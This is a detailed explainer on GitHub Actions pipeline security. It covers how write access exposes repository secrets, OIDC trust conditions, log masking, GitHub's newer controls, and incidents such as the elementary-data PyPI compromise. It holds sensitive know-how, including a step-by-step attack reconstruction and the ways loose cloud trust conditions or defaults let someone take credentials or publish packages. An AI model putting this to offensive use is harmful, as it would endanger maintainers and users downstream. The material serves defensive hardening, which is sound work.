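Here W is the workflow, J the job, C the event that triggered it, j the step's position in the job, and P the permissions that the step may use. C is included because the permissions an action needs can depend on the event. For example, the action that lists changed files gets the list from GitHub when it runs on a pull request, but for a push it can compare commits on the runner and needs no permissions. Developers create a first policy by running the workflow in an observation mode, with versions of the actions they trust, and reviewing the permissions it records.

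Moazen and colleagues tested ten attacks on workflows from eight popular repositories, including Node.js and the JavaScript library axios. They replaced an action in each workflow with a malicious version that misused the job's permissions, for example to add a backdoor or dismiss security alerts. All ten worked on the ordinary runner, and Granite blocked them all. In some attacks, they also tried to bypass Granite, for example by looking for the real token or reusing another step's substitute.

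They also examined 42 jobs that gave some steps more access than they needed. On average, six steps per job had write access and only one used it, so Granite could remove that access from about 83% of those steps. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite. In a separate compatibility test of 48 jobs, 39 worked on both runners and eight failed on both. The last failed only on Granite, because it needed the machine's Docker service, which Granite blocks to keep steps from escaping their container.

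Of the 12,915 jobs the researchers examined, 46.3% would give at least one step a permission that only another step needed, even if the developer had set the job's permissions exactly right. That percentage is probably too high as a measure of the danger, since many of the extra permissions only allow reading. Of the 39 jobs that ran successfully in the compatibility test, 38 had a step with unnecessary permissions. That number fell to 14 when the researchers excluded three read permissions that expose only public information in a public repository.

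Granite protects only GITHUB_TOKEN. A malicious step can still use any secrets, PATs or OIDC tokens available to it, and it can alter files that a later step will commit. Granite would offer some protection against someone who can push ordinary code, since a changed test script would get only the permissions of the step that runs it. But someone who can edit the workflow can change its `runs-on` line to send the job to a runner without Granite.

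## Which secrets a pushed job can read

Anyone who can push a workflow file can obtain any of the repository's secrets and any organisation secret the repository is allowed to use. *Secure use*, GitHub's security advice for Actions, states that any user with write access to a repository "has read access to all secrets" in it. Older GitHub documentation instead told developers that they could use and read secrets in a workflow if they had permission to edit the workflow file.

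A pipeline can hardly avoid exposing secrets to the jobs that use them, because a cloud provider or package registry accepts only the real password, and whoever writes the workflow chooses the commands that handle it. The secrets' names are easy to find because existing workflows contain them. According to GitHub, the settings page for adding repository secrets also lists the environment and organisation secrets available to the repository.

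GitHub's sentence is too broad in two cases. A write token that can't change workflow files gives access only to secrets that existing jobs request. An environment can also withhold its secrets from a job, but only if an administrator has set rules for that environment. In a blog post on secret management, GitHub describes a fictional company, MonaCorp, that deploys a web application to development, test and production environments, each with its own credential. Without such rules, someone with write access could create a branch, edit the workflow there and deploy to production with the production credential.

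GitHub's *Secrets reference* limits a workflow to 100 repository secrets, 100 organisation secrets and 100 secrets from an environment. If the organisation shares more than 100 secrets with the repository, the workflow can use only the first 100 of them in alphabetical order.

In *Not So Secret*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Alavidze (2025) used write access in a live demonstration to take a repository's secrets despite its branch protection rules. Alavidze, who directs security engineering at the company Zello, then demonstrated environments with protection rules and OIDC with narrow conditions as defences. GitHub documents the behaviour that the attack relied on, so it isn't a bug that GitHub could simply fix.

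### Using a secret and managing it

The right to create, replace or delete a secret depends on where it is stored, and doesn't always match the ability to use the secret in a job. The table applies to repositories that belong to an organisation.

| Where the secret is stored | Who can manage it | Which jobs can use it | When GitHub reads the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Anyone with write access | Any job in the repository that names it | When the run joins the queue |
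| Organisation | Organisation owners | Any job that names it, in a repository that may use it | When the run joins the queue |
| Environment | Repository administrators | Jobs that name the environment and pass its rules | When the job starts |

A developer with write access can use an organisation secret but can't replace it. They can override it in a repository they can write to by creating a repository secret with the same name, because GitHub uses the repository's secret when the names match. For example, suppose an organisation shares a token for uploading test reports to an outside service. A developer could create a repository secret with the same name, containing a token for their own account, and the repository's reports would go to that account. Environment secrets can't be overridden this way because they take priority over repository and organisation secrets.

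GitHub (2025) made managing secrets a separate permission that organisations can include in custom roles. An organisation could use this to let somebody replace expired passwords without letting them push code. GitHub also plans to remove secret management from the write role. This would stop a developer from overwriting credentials, but the developer could still read them through a job. GitHub's planned scoped secrets address that problem.

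The timing in the last column lets a reviewer approve a job before it receives an environment's secrets. It also means that it is too late to delete a repository secret once a malicious run is waiting for a machine, because GitHub has already read the value. Revoking the credential at the service that issued it is safer because that makes every copy useless.

### Masking in logs

Everyone who can read a repository can view its workflow runs, so a password in a log could reach many more people than those with write access. To prevent this, the runner masks secrets by replacing their values with asterisks before they appear in the log.

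Masking is useful against accidents. A deployment tool might fail and print its whole configuration, password included, and the developer who chose the tool may not have known that it does this. But the runner mostly looks for exact copies of the values it knows, so it can miss a secret in several ordinary situations:

- A secret contains a block of structured data, such as JSON, and a tool prints only one field.
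- A job uses a private key to create a temporary token and prints the token. The workflow can ask the runner to mask the token too, but somebody has to remember to do it.
- A secret comes from somewhere other than the current job, so the runner doesn't know its value.
- A credential exceeds GitHub's size limit of 48 KB. GitHub suggests committing it as an encrypted file and storing only the passphrase as a secret, but the runner doesn't mask the decrypted contents.

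The runner also recognises some common formats, such as npm tokens and database connection strings, even if nobody stored them as secrets.

None of this stops someone who controls the job, because they can change a value's form before printing it, or send it over the network so that it never appears in the log. GitHub calls redaction "not a true security boundary". *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that GitHub's security researchers warned in 2021 that masking doesn't really protect secrets, because code in the workflow can still read them.

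In November, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a scanner that searches logs for credentials after a run ends. It looks for known providers' credential formats and links each alert to the log. The scanner is off by default and available only to enterprises with certain paid licences. It sends no notifications during the preview, so somebody has to check the list of alerts. It can help a company discover an accidental leak, but the credential may already have been public for some time.

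### Other tokens within a job's reach

A job's GITHUB_TOKEN adds little for a developer who already has the write role, but it can help someone with a narrower credential. For example, someone with a deploy key can't use the key to call GitHub's API. But they can apparently use it to push a workflow, and the workflow's job can then call the API with its GITHUB_TOKEN, including to edit releases.

Projects often store another credential as a secret when a pipeline needs to change a second repository. If a developer stores their own classic PAT, everyone who can push to the first repository can obtain a token for every repository that the developer can access, including personal ones. GitHub therefore advises against ever using a classic PAT or a personal account's SSH keys in a workflow. It recommends a deploy key for the second repository or, failing that, a GitHub App with access to selected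 repositories.

Secret stores can widen access in a similar way. These are separate services, such as HashiCorp Vault, where a company keeps its credentials in one place. The pipeline needs a login for the store, and the company may keep that login as a GitHub secret. A job that obtains the login can fetch every credential it unlocks. In GitHub's MonaCorp example, each environment has its own login that unlocks only what that environment needs.

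### Credentials left on self-hosted runners

A job on one of GitHub's own runners can read only what GitHub supplied. A self-hosted runner, however, may be an ordinary server that runs many jobs in succession. Its owner may have left SSH keys or access tokens on it, and earlier jobs may have left files. It may also be able to contact a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud server can get the server's own credentials. GitHub tells administrators to assume that any user who can start a workflow has access to all of this.

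Someone who pushes code can choose the machine that runs the job. If an organisation shares a runner between projects, write access to a minor project can therefore expose credentials from an important one. Administrators can reduce this risk by dividing runners into groups and choosing which repositories may use each group.

Environment rules are also weaker on self-hosted runners. Suppose a production deployment runs on one after a colleague approves it. Someone could push a different job to the same machine, alter its software, and capture the production secret when an approved deployment next runs there. GitHub warns that jobs on these runners remain at risk even with required reviewers, because they don't run in isolation.

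OWASP recommends destroying the runner's environment after each job. GitHub cautions that this may not be enough, because a self-hosted runner isn't guaranteed to run only one job, and one job may be able to see secrets that another passes on the command line. GitHub also offers "just-in-time" runners, which run at most one job before GitHub removes them from the repository, but a company that reuses the underlying hardware still has to clean it between jobs.

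### Logging in to a cloud with OIDC

A job that logs in with an OIDC token needs no stored cloud password, so the conditions set by the cloud account's owner determine what someone who pushes code can reach.

Suppose the repository my-org/my-repo deploys a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The owner creates a role in AWS, which is a set of permissions that a job can take on, and lets it replace the website's files. The role has a trust condition that specifies which GitHub jobs may use it. A loose condition might be:

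```json
"StringLike": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
    "repo:my-org/my-repo:*"
}
```

Here "sub" is the token's subject, which identifies the job. The asterisk matches anything, so AWS accepts every job in the repository. A developer could push a branch called "try-something" with a workflow that logs in to this role, and then replace the website without a review. The workflow has to give the job permission to request an OIDC token, but the developer can add that permission too.

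A narrower condition accepts only jobs on the main branch:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
    "repo:my-org/my-repo:ref:refs/heads/main"
}
```

Another option is to accept only jobs that use the production environment:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
    "repo:my-org/my-repo:environment:production"
}
```

According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, if a job names an environment, the subject contains the environment's name and leaves out the branch. Without an environment, the subject contains "pull_request" for a `pull_request` run and the branch or tag for other runs. The table applies these rules to the three conditions. Every subject here begins with "repo:my-org/my-repo:", which the second column omits.

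| Job | Rest of the subject | Any job | Main only | Production only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to main | `ref:refs/heads/main` | accepted | accepted | refused |
| Push to try-something | `ref:refs/heads/try-something` | accepted | refused | refused |
| New tag v1.4.1 | `ref:refs/tags/v1.4.1` | accepted | refused | refused |
| Pull request from try-something | `pull_request` | accepted | refused | refused |
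| Push to try-something, naming the production environment | `environment:production` | accepted | refused | accepted, if GitHub lets the job use the environment |

The last row is easy to overlook. A developer can write "production" in a workflow on any branch, and AWS can't determine the branch from the resulting token. If the environment has no rules, the third condition accepts jobs from anyone who can push a workflow. If the environment has a rule that admits only main, GitHub won't run the job from "try-something", so the job never gets the token. Similarly, the main-only condition keeps out unreviewed code only if the project also restricts pushes to main.

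Access through OIDC expires even if the condition is loose, and a thief has to run another job to renew it. The expiry may not help much if one job is enough to replace a website.

Loose conditions occur in practice. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring GitHub to AWS keyless authentication flaws* reported AWS roles in real use that untrusted GitHub jobs could assume, and described a misconfiguration at a UK government body. Hahn's (2024) conference slides showed a similar mistake in GitLab, where a condition ended in an asterisk after the project's name. The role could upload files to the storage for a staging website. Hahn recommended restricting such roles further so that developers couldn't misuse the pipeline's access.

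### Which claims a pusher can choose

The token contains several claims, or statements about the job, and the subject is one of them. GitHub signs them all, so a pusher can't forge them, but some record choices the pusher made. Cloud owners can also use other claims in their conditions, if the provider supports them.

| Claim | What it records | Can a pusher choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| `ref` | The branch or tag that started the run | Yes, except for protected branches and tags |
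| `environment` | The environment that the job names | Yes, if the environment's rules admit the job |
| `event_name` | The trigger, such as a push | Yes, from those available to people with write access |
| `workflow` | The workflow's name | Yes |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | Yes |
| `runner_environment` | Whether the runner is GitHub's or self-hosted | Yes, if both are available |
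| `actor` | The account that started the run | No, but someone with a stolen PAT acts as its owner |
| `repository_id`, `repository_owner_id` | The repository and its owner | No |
| `repo_property_*` | Labels that the organisation attaches to repositories | No, because only administrators can edit them |

A condition on the workflow's name gives little protection, because a pusher can give a new workflow the same name as the trusted one. The audience claim, `aud`, is weaker still. A workflow can request a different audience, so this claim alone doesn't prove where a job came from. By default, it contains the web address of the repository's owner, and GitHub suggests using it to restrict a role to one organisation. A safe condition needs at least one claim that outsiders can't choose, and another that most pushers can't choose either.

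Since July 15, 2026, the default subject for new repositories has also included permanent IDs for the repository and its owner. GitHub added them because someone could otherwise register an abandoned account name, recreate the repository and get tokens with the old subject. Existing repositories keep the previous format unless an administrator opts in or somebody renames or transfers the repository. The cloud owner then has to update the trust condition. The IDs don't affect what an insider can do, because they are the same for every branch in a repository.

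Organisations can also use the `job_workflow_ref` claim to accept only jobs from a particular reusable workflow, a shared file that other workflows can call. The claim gives the file's repository, path and branch. If a cloud role accepts only the version on main in a central repository, a developer elsewhere in the organisation can call the file but can't change its steps. However, if the shared workflow runs a build script from the calling repository, the developer can edit that script, and its commands may be able to use the cloud credentials.

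## Controls between a push and the secrets

GitHub can reject a push, refuse to start the run it triggers, withhold secrets from the job, or limit where the job can send them. Most of these controls do nothing until an administrator sets them up, and some are available only for certain repositories, depending partly on the owner's plan. Besides the Free plan, GitHub sells Pro to individuals and Team and Enterprise to organisations.

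| Control | When it takes effect | Public repositories | Private repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch protection and rulesets | When a push or merge would change a covered branch or tag | All plans | Pro, Team, Enterprise |
| Required review by code owners | Before a merge | All plans | Pro, Team, Enterprise |
| Rules against changing certain paths | When GitHub receives a push | Not available | Team, Enterprise |
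| Execution policies | Before a run starts | All plans | Some plans |
| Automatic hold on suspicious runs | Before a run starts | All plans | Not available |
| Environment branch limits | Before a job starts | All plans | Pro, Team, Enterprise |
| Environment reviewers | Before a job starts | All plans | Enterprise |

### Branch protection and rulesets

A branch protection rule sets conditions for changing a branch. A typical rule for main requires a pull request, at least one approval and passing tests. Rulesets are GitHub's newer system for the same purpose. They can also cover tags, and an organisation can apply one ruleset to many repositories. Griffiths (2026), a developer advocate at GitHub, noted in October that projects can now convert their old rules to rulesets in bulk.

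Neither system stops a job from running on an unprotected branch, but other controls rely on these systems. For example, if an environment gives its secrets only to jobs on main, someone who wants those secrets must first get a change into main.

GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but a developer acting alone could add a commit to a colleague's pull request and then approve the pull request. A project can prevent this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. It can also have GitHub cancel earlier approvals when new commits arrive.

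A workflow job can sometimes give the approval that a pull request needs. Houwing explains that workflows could originally approve pull requests, and that this was enough to satisfy a rule requiring approvals. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left workflow approvals on by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break. In a project that still allows them, someone who can push a workflow may not need a colleague's approval. Required tests have a similar weakness, because someone with certain write tokens can report a test as passed when no test has run.

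Administrators can bypass branch protection by default, though a project can apply the rules to them too. A ruleset instead lists who may bypass it, which can include teams, apps and deploy keys. In both systems, a repository administrator can remove the repository's own rules, and so can a thief who has an administrator's classic PAT with the `repo` scope. A ruleset that belongs to the organisation gives stronger protection because repository administrators can't edit it.

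Tags need their own rule, since protecting main doesn't stop anyone from tagging an unreviewed commit. A ruleset can also block everyone outside its bypass list from creating or updating any branch. They then have to contribute from forks, and GitHub runs their pull requests without secrets. This is effective, but it removes most of the write role's purpose.

### Review by code owners

A file called CODEOWNERS assigns parts of a repository to people or teams. A project can require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to their files, and GitHub recommends doing this for workflow files. The project with the example workflow might use these lines:

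```text
/.github/    @my-org/build-team
/Makefile    @my-org/build-team
/configure   @my-org/build-team
```

The first line covers workflows, local actions and the CODEOWNERS file, if the project keeps it in that directory. If nobody owned CODEOWNERS, a developer could remove the build team's ownership with an ordinary approval and then change a workflow. The other two lines cover the scripts that the example workflow runs.

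Under an ordinary approval rule, any colleague with write access can approve a workflow change, even one who knows little about the pipeline. Owner review requires approval from a member of the build team, who should understand the pipeline. It also prevents a CI job from approving the change, because the job's token isn't a member of that team.

Owner review, like any review before a merge, may come after the change has run on its author's branch. It therefore protects secrets only if the project also restricts them to the main branch.

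### Rules that reject pushes to chosen paths

A push ruleset can reject any push that changes certain paths, on any branch. If a project restricts `.github/workflows`, a developer can't add a workflow even on a new branch. This stops the direct form of poisoned pipeline execution before a run can start.

Push rulesets and the separate workflow permission on tokens can both block pushes that change workflow files. The token permission's effect depends on the type of credential and how its owner configured it. A push ruleset applies to everyone who isn't on its bypass list, including people who push with SSH keys, so it is more dependable for a private repository.

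The drawback is that most developers can no longer propose a workflow change in a pull request, because they can't push the branch that would contain it. Someone on the bypass list has to make the change for them. They can't use a fork instead, because the rules also cover the repository's forks.

Existing workflows, including those on old branches, are still exposed to the indirect form. A project could also restrict who edits its scripts and tests, but few teams could work if only a handful of people could edit tests. Public repositories can't use push rulesets, so open-source projects have to protect their secrets at a later stage.

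### Environments

An environment can withhold its secrets from a job after a workflow run has started. Suppose a website project copies its deployment key from the repository's secrets into an environment called "production", which allows only jobs on the main branch. A developer then pushes a workflow to a branch called "try-something", with a job that names this environment. GitHub refuses to run the job because the branch isn't main, so the key never reaches a runner. The project also has to delete the original repository secret, or any job could still use it.

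A branch limit's protection for secrets is only as strong as the project's control over the branches it admits. A pattern such as `release/*` admits every branch whose name begins with `release/`, and a developer can create one unless a ruleset prevents it. Tag patterns have the same weakness. A project can instead limit an environment to protected branches, but GitHub lets every branch use the environment if the repository has no branch protection rules.

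Until December 2025, pull requests were another gap, because GitHub checked the rule against the name of the source branch, which the contributor chooses. GitHub now checks it against the branch or other reference on which the job runs. A `pull_request` job runs on the trial merge, whose name has the form `refs/pull/123/merge`, so a rule that allows only main blocks it. A `pull_request_target` job counts as running on the default branch, so the same rule allows it. If a workflow with that trigger names the production environment and runs a contributor's code, the rule doesn't protect the key.

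An environment can also require human approval. An administrator lists up to six people or teams, and one of them has to approve the job before it can start or access the environment's secrets. The job fails if nobody approves it within 30 days.

Two defaults weaken an environment's review requirement. A reviewer who starts a run can approve their own job unless an administrator turns on a setting that prevents self-review. Repository administrators can also skip the environment's rules unless someone disables that option, and even then they can change the rules.

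Reviewers can approve a job through GitHub's API as well as on the website. A thief with a reviewer's classic PAT could push a job and approve it with the same token, if the project allows self-review. If it doesn't, the thief needs a second reviewer's token, or a second reviewer who approves the job without looking closely. Reviewers should check the build scripts as well as the workflow, because their approval gives the secret to a machine that runs both.

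Required reviewers aren't available for private repositories on the Team plan, so many companies have to rely on branch limits. These work well if nobody can change main on their own.

### Execution policies

The policies GitHub introduced in June 2026 take effect before a run starts. They can permit particular users, roles and apps, including Dependabot and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, to start workflows. GitHub presents this as a way to let someone contribute code without letting them run the pipeline. Administrators can set policies for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise, according to GitHub's *About Actions policies*.

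GitHub made the policies generally available on September 17. After the preview, it added features including rules for individual workflow files (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). A team can now reserve `deploy.yml` for a named group and let everyone run the tests.

That rule wouldn't by itself protect a deployment key stored as a repository secret. A developer outside the group could edit the test workflow to read the key, and the policy would allow the run. The team would also have to put the key in an environment limited to certain branches, or stop that developer from starting any workflow.

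Developers who can't start workflows still need their code tested. A colleague could start the tests on the developer's branch. GitHub would check whether the colleague was allowed to start the run, but the job would execute the developer's code. So the colleague would have to read the code before starting the tests, much as a maintainer does before approving a stranger's pull request.

A policy also doesn't help if a thief has the PAT of someone who is allowed to start workflows, because GitHub treats the thief as that person. A policy is more useful for accounts and apps that never need the pipeline. The translation company's app from the earlier example has to push text files but may have no reason to start a workflow. If a policy leaves the app out, its pushes don't start runs, which blocks both the direct and the indirect form.

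Policies can also restrict which events trigger workflows. An organisation might let only maintainers use `workflow_dispatch`, which would keep other developers from manually starting a release. Those developers could still change a workflow on their own branch to run on a push, unless the policy also restricted the `push` event.

Administrators can first try a policy in evaluate mode, in which GitHub records the runs it would have blocked but lets them continue. This helps because a mistake in a policy could stop every deployment in an organisation. According to Smith, GitHub's documentation lists evaluate mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, the GitHub-hosted version of the Enterprise plan.

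### The automatic hold and the logged-in session

On July 28, 2026, GitHub began holding potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories. It was responding to attackers who used stolen credentials to push workflows that collected pipeline secrets. Projects don't have to configure anything, but a collaborator has to approve each held run while logged in to GitHub's website.

The website requirement matters because a PAT works with Git and GitHub's API but can't be used to log in to the website. Logging in takes the user's password or a passkey (a cryptographic login stored on a device), and often a second factor such as a code from a phone. Someone who finds a PAT in a leaked file can therefore push a malicious workflow but can't approve the run that GitHub holds.

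Some other approvals on GitHub don't have this separation. In April 2025, GitHub (2025) described an approval step for some runs connected with pull requests. People with write access could approve these runs on the website, and anyone holding a token with write permission for Actions could approve them through the API. If a stolen token had both that permission and permission to push, the thief could use it to push code and approve the run.

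Requiring a logged-in session for approval doesn't help if the attacker has one too. Malicious software on a developer's computer may be able to copy the browser's session and any tokens stored there. If it can control the logged-in browser, it may also be able to click the approval button. GitHub doesn't say that the approval has to come from someone other than the person who pushed, so one stolen session might be enough to push and approve.

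The hold also depends on the person who approves the run. A maintainer who sees a colleague's name on a held run may assume GitHub has made a mistake. TechRepublic advises checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests, and whether it downloads or runs unfamiliar code. It also recommends passing unclear cases to someone else instead of approving them to clear the queue.

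Finally, the hold applies only if GitHub recognises the run as suspicious. GitHub hasn't explained how it does this, but it describes the attacks as malicious workflows. A small change to a test script that an existing workflow runs could be harder to distinguish from normal work. Private repositories don't have the hold, although they often contain credentials for a company's production systems.

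### The network firewall

Jobs on GitHub-hosted runners can normally connect to any internet address, so a malicious job that has obtained a secret can send it anywhere. GitHub is building a firewall to limit these connections.

In its March roadmap, GitHub planned to run the firewall outside the job's virtual machine, so that an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't switch it off. An organisation would list the domains and IP addresses its jobs may contact, and the kinds of web request they may make. It could first monitor the traffic to learn which connections its jobs needed, then block the rest.

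As of July 2026, GitHub described a technical preview that records outbound traffic, with blocking planned for later. These records can help a company discover a theft and work out which credentials to revoke, but they don't stop the thief from getting the credentials.

Blocking outbound connections would stop a job from sending a secret to an unknown server, but the job could still misuse the secret at an allowed service. For example, a release job must contact its package registry, so malicious code in that job could publish a package without sending the credential anywhere else. The plan covers only GitHub's own runners, so companies with self-hosted runners have to set up their own network restrictions.

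### What GitHub promised in March

Two of the roadmap's promises concern secrets directly, and the first is scoped secrets. At present, any job in a repository can use a repository secret by naming it. A job could use a scoped secret only if it met the secret's conditions, such as a specific branch, environment or workflow file path.

According to GitHub, modified or unexpected workflows would not receive these secrets. How well this works may depend on the conditions an administrator chooses. If a secret were tied only to the path of `deploy.yml`, a developer might still be able to get it by editing that file on their own branch. Also requiring the `main` branch should prevent this if the project protects `main`.

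Scoped secrets would also help organisations that share workflows between repositories. A repository that calls a shared workflow often has to pass secrets to it, so developers in that repository can use the same secrets in other jobs. GitHub plans to let an organisation tie a secret to the shared workflow itself. The secret would then never pass through the calling repository, though a build script from that repository might still run on the same machine as the secret.

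Under the second promised change, the write role would no longer include secret management. Developers could still use secrets in a job, so this change needs to be paired with scoped secrets.

GitHub doesn't appear to have released either change by early December 2026. Its July summary of completed work didn't include them, and its changelog doesn't appear to have announced them since. The table compares the main promises with what GitHub had released.

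| Promise from March 2026 | Original target | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Execution policies | Preview in 3–6 months, general release in 6 | Preview on June 18, general release on September 17 |
| Workflow lockfiles | Preview in 3–6 months, general release in 6 | General release on October 28 |
| Scoped secrets | Preview in 3–6 months, general release in 6 | Apparently not released |
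| Secret management removed from the write role | General release in 3–6 months | Apparently not released |
| Network firewall | Public preview in 6–9 months | Technical preview that records traffic, as of July |

A workflow lockfile records the exact commit of every third-party action the workflow uses, including actions that other actions call. The workflow can still refer to a readable tag, but GitHub runs the recorded commit even if somebody moves the tag (GitHub, 2026). This protects a project from changes in other people's repositories. It does much less against someone with write access to the project itself, because the lockfile is in the repository and they can change it on their own branch.

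GitHub delivered the controls on who may start a workflow roughly on schedule, but the changes to secrets are late. An environment is still the main way to keep a stored secret from someone who can push workflow files.

### The dispute over defaults

Most of these controls are optional, and critics argue that optional controls mainly protect projects that already pay attention to security. Maintainers of other projects reasonably assume that GitHub's defaults are safe. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) similarly concludes that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the new tools.

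A spring 2026 scan of the workflows behind packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, found that 91% of the packages that used third-party actions referred to at least one by a movable tag. Two-thirds had at least one workflow without a `permissions` setting. Hundreds still used a tag to refer to tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that attackers had compromised a year earlier.

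These numbers show that many projects don't take precautions that have existed for years, but not how many of those projects are in serious danger. For example, a workflow without a `permissions` setting is fairly safe if the repository's default is read-only, and a compromised action can do little in a job that has no valuable credentials. But an attacker can search thousands of public repositories for exposed ones.

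GitGuardian's *Future of GitHub Actions Security* is more positive about GitHub's approach. GitGuardian, which detects leaked credentials, considers central policies better than expecting every maintainer to assess the risks of each workflow perfectly. This is a good argument for a large organisation with a security team, but a volunteer who maintains one package has no such team and still has to find out that the policies exist.

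GitHub's staff have replied to critics that changing a default breaks pipelines people depend on. A stricter default could stop a project from publishing an urgent security fix, and its maintainers might not understand why. This concern has influenced several decisions. According to Houwing, GitHub kept letting workflows approve pull requests by default for this reason.

The critics accept that pipelines would break, but they see this as part of the purpose, because attackers exploit existing workflows. They also suggest stricter defaults for public repositories than for private ones. A compromised public package can reach millions of people who had no say in how its maintainers configured GitHub, while a broken private pipeline mostly affects its owner.

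GitHub has since moved some way towards the critics' position. In a public discussion before the December 2025 changes, it acknowledged that risky events needed more restrictions. In 2026 it changed several defaults, introducing the July hold, the new limits on the checkout action and the shared cache, and the block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, dates the checkout change in older supported versions to July 20. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) acknowledges that the cache limit makes caching worse for a small number of workflows.

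GitHub introduced the `pull_request_target` block in stages to limit disruption. It first ran the block in evaluate mode, so that maintainers could see which workflows would stop working, and then enforced it for two hours on November 9 and again on November 16. As GitHub had announced, affected workflows failed with an explanatory message during those periods. Only the July hold does much against someone who already has write access, because an ordinary push avoids the other new defaults. GitHub has not met critics' requests to make GITHUB_TOKEN read-only by default in every public repository, rather than only in newer ones, or to require fixed versions of actions in any workflow that can request an OIDC token. Lockfiles make it much easier to use fixed versions, but each project decides whether to adopt them unless an administrator makes them compulsory.

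## How write access leads to a published package or release

Most people who use an open-source package install it from a registry such as PyPI or npm, not from GitHub. The registry has its own accounts and its own list of who may publish each package, so a developer who can push to the project's repository may not be on that list. That developer can often still publish through the project's CI/CD pipeline, which has permission to do so. For some kinds of software, pushing to the repository is enough to make a release.

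### Taking a stored registry token

Many projects store a registry token as a repository secret. In its guide to publishing Node.js packages, GitHub suggests a secret called NPM_TOKEN, which the release workflow passes to npm. Someone who can push a workflow can take this token and publish from their own computer. Even if that person is removed from the project on GitHub, the token works until somebody revokes it at the registry. In spring 2026, roughly 44,000 PyPI packages still had a token like this stored as a repository secret.

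PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of two packages, litellm and telnyx, that appeared on PyPI after a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, exposed one of these tokens. The releases collected more credentials from the machines of people who installed them. The token leaked through a third-party tool rather than a push, but a registry accepts a valid token from anyone.

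### Starting the release workflow

Someone with a write token can publish a package without seeing the registry's credential if an existing workflow will use the credential for them. In the example workflow in npm's documentation, pushing a tag that begins with "v" starts a job that builds, tests and publishes the package. Other projects start their release workflow manually.

In April 2026 an attacker used a manual start against elementary-data, a Python tool for monitoring data quality with more than a million downloads a month. Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, reconstructed the attack:

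1. At 22:10:14 UTC on April 24, an outsider commented on an old pull request. One of the project's workflows inserted the text of comments into a shell command, so the outsider could run commands in its job.
2. The attacker used the job's GITHUB_TOKEN to create a commit outside every branch, a version tag for that commit, and a GitHub release.
3. With the same token, they started the project's release workflow. It fetched the tagged code, built it, and uploaded the result with a PyPI username and password stored as secrets.
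4. The malicious version reached PyPI at 22:20:47, ten and a half minutes after the comment. The same run published a container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, under the tag "latest".

The job that ran the attacker's commands didn't need PyPI credentials. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), its GITHUB_TOKEN had write access because the workflow had no `permissions` setting. A read-only token would have stopped the attack before the commit.

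Restricting the environment to the project's main branch, master, might not have stopped the attack. The workflow took the tag as an input and fetched its code later, so a run started from master would have satisfied the restriction and still built the attacker's commit. A required reviewer would have been more likely to stop it, especially since the attacker's release was titled with a string of random letters.

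Masiero reports in *Script Injection and Data Theft* that the maintainers removed the malicious files a little over 11 hours after the upload. They also replaced the project's credentials and deleted the vulnerable workflow. Masiero writes that the attacker introduced the code in a pull request, but Sharma found that the attacker never opened one. Both agree that the attacker didn't have to change the master branch.

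### Waiting for the next release

Anyone who can push to the branch a project releases from can also leave a change there and let the project publish it. This happened in July 2025 to the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the Visual Studio Code editor.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project had an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in its configuration for CodeBuild, Amazon's build service. An attacker obtained the token and committed malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the code was automatically included in version 1.84.0. The attacker needed no credential for the extension marketplace, because the project's normal release process published that version.

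AWS (2025) explains in a related bulletin how the token became exposed. CodeBuild needs a credential to fetch a project's code, and it could also build pull requests from strangers. Code in a pull request could read the credential from the build machine's memory. If the credential had been read-only, the attacker couldn't have committed anything with it. AWS now advises customers to revoke write permission unless it is absolutely necessary.

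The malicious code reached users but failed to run because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS replaced the credentials and released version 1.85.0 without the code.

In January 2026, AWS disclosed another CodeBuild problem that could have had a similar result. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that the filters for trusted accounts were too loose in four of its public repositories, including its JavaScript development kit. An outsider with a suitable account number could have gained administrative permissions over those repositories.

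### Changing a release on GitHub itself

Command-line tools and desktop programs often reach users as files attached to a GitHub release. The "Contents" permission that lets a token push also lets it create releases, upload files to them, and delete or replace files in existing ones. Anyone with such a token can therefore replace the program behind an existing download link without changing code or starting a workflow. Many projects publish checksums, hashes that users can check their download against, but these don't help if they are in the same release, because the token holder can replace them too.

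GitHub has an optional setting for immutable releases. Once a project turns it on, nobody can change a new release's files or move its tag after publication. Someone with a write token can still publish a new release, and can still change releases published before the setting was turned on.

### Registries that read tags

A developer publishes version 1.4.0 of a Go package by pushing a tag called v1.4.0, with no separate upload. Go's tools find the package by its repository's address. They normally download it through a Google service that keeps copies, and compare it with a public list of hashes. The copies and hashes make it hard to change a version that people already use, but they don't stop anyone with write access from tagging a new one.

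Packagist is the main registry for PHP. A maintainer registers a repository once, and Packagist then lists the repository's tags as versions. PHP's package tool, Composer, usually downloads the code from GitHub.

In both systems, anyone who can push a tag can publish, even with a deploy key that can't use GitHub's API. Publishing this way runs no job and uses no secret, so a project can't rely on environments, execution policies or the workflow permission to prevent it and has to restrict who can create version tags.

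### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing replaces the stored registry token with the job's OIDC token. PyPI offered it by 2023. According to GitHub (2025), npm made it generally available in July 2025, and the main registries for .NET, Ruby and Rust packages also support it.

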